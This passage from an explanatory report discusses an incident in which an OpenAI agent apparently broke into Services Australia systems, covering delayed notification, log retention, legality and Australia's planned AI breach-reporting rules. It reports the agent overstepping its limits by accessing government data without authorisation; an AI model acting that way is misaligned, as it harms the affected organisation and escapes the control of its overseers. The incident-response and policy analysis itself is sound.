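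Because of the delay, Services Australia could have lost its half of the record. If it had kept logs for only 90 days, as CloudTrail's free event history does, the entries would have been deleted on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email. Staff who receive such a notice should therefore save the logs before testing whether the vulnerability is real. Even six months of logs may not be enough. OpenAI told the inquiry that it was reviewing agent tests from as far back as November 2025, so an organisation that heard from it in October could have needed logs that were eleven months old.

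Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited to learn more of the facts, and that it had learned to notify others even with partial information. Notifying early is the better policy because the affected organisation may have the missing facts. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It said it was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. Australia has to rely on both companies for these findings unless the affected websites kept their own logs.

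In October the government was still considering whether the break-in had breached Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator page, nevertheless states that the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law. It also reports that the Australian Federal Police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, but that doesn't mean OpenAI acted lawfully. OpenAI had developed the agent and was running it for its own purposes, so there was no separate customer to share the blame. Even so, the records alone couldn't establish whether the company had committed an offence.

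In November, the government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, these include requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. The government also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. HeadTopics reports that one option is a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, and that companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties. None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

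At the time of the break-in, OpenAI could decide whether to tell the government. Reuters reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this. A reporting deadline would remove that choice and could have eliminated most of the 29 days between 12 August and the email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August unless the law also required the company to check its agents' records sooner.
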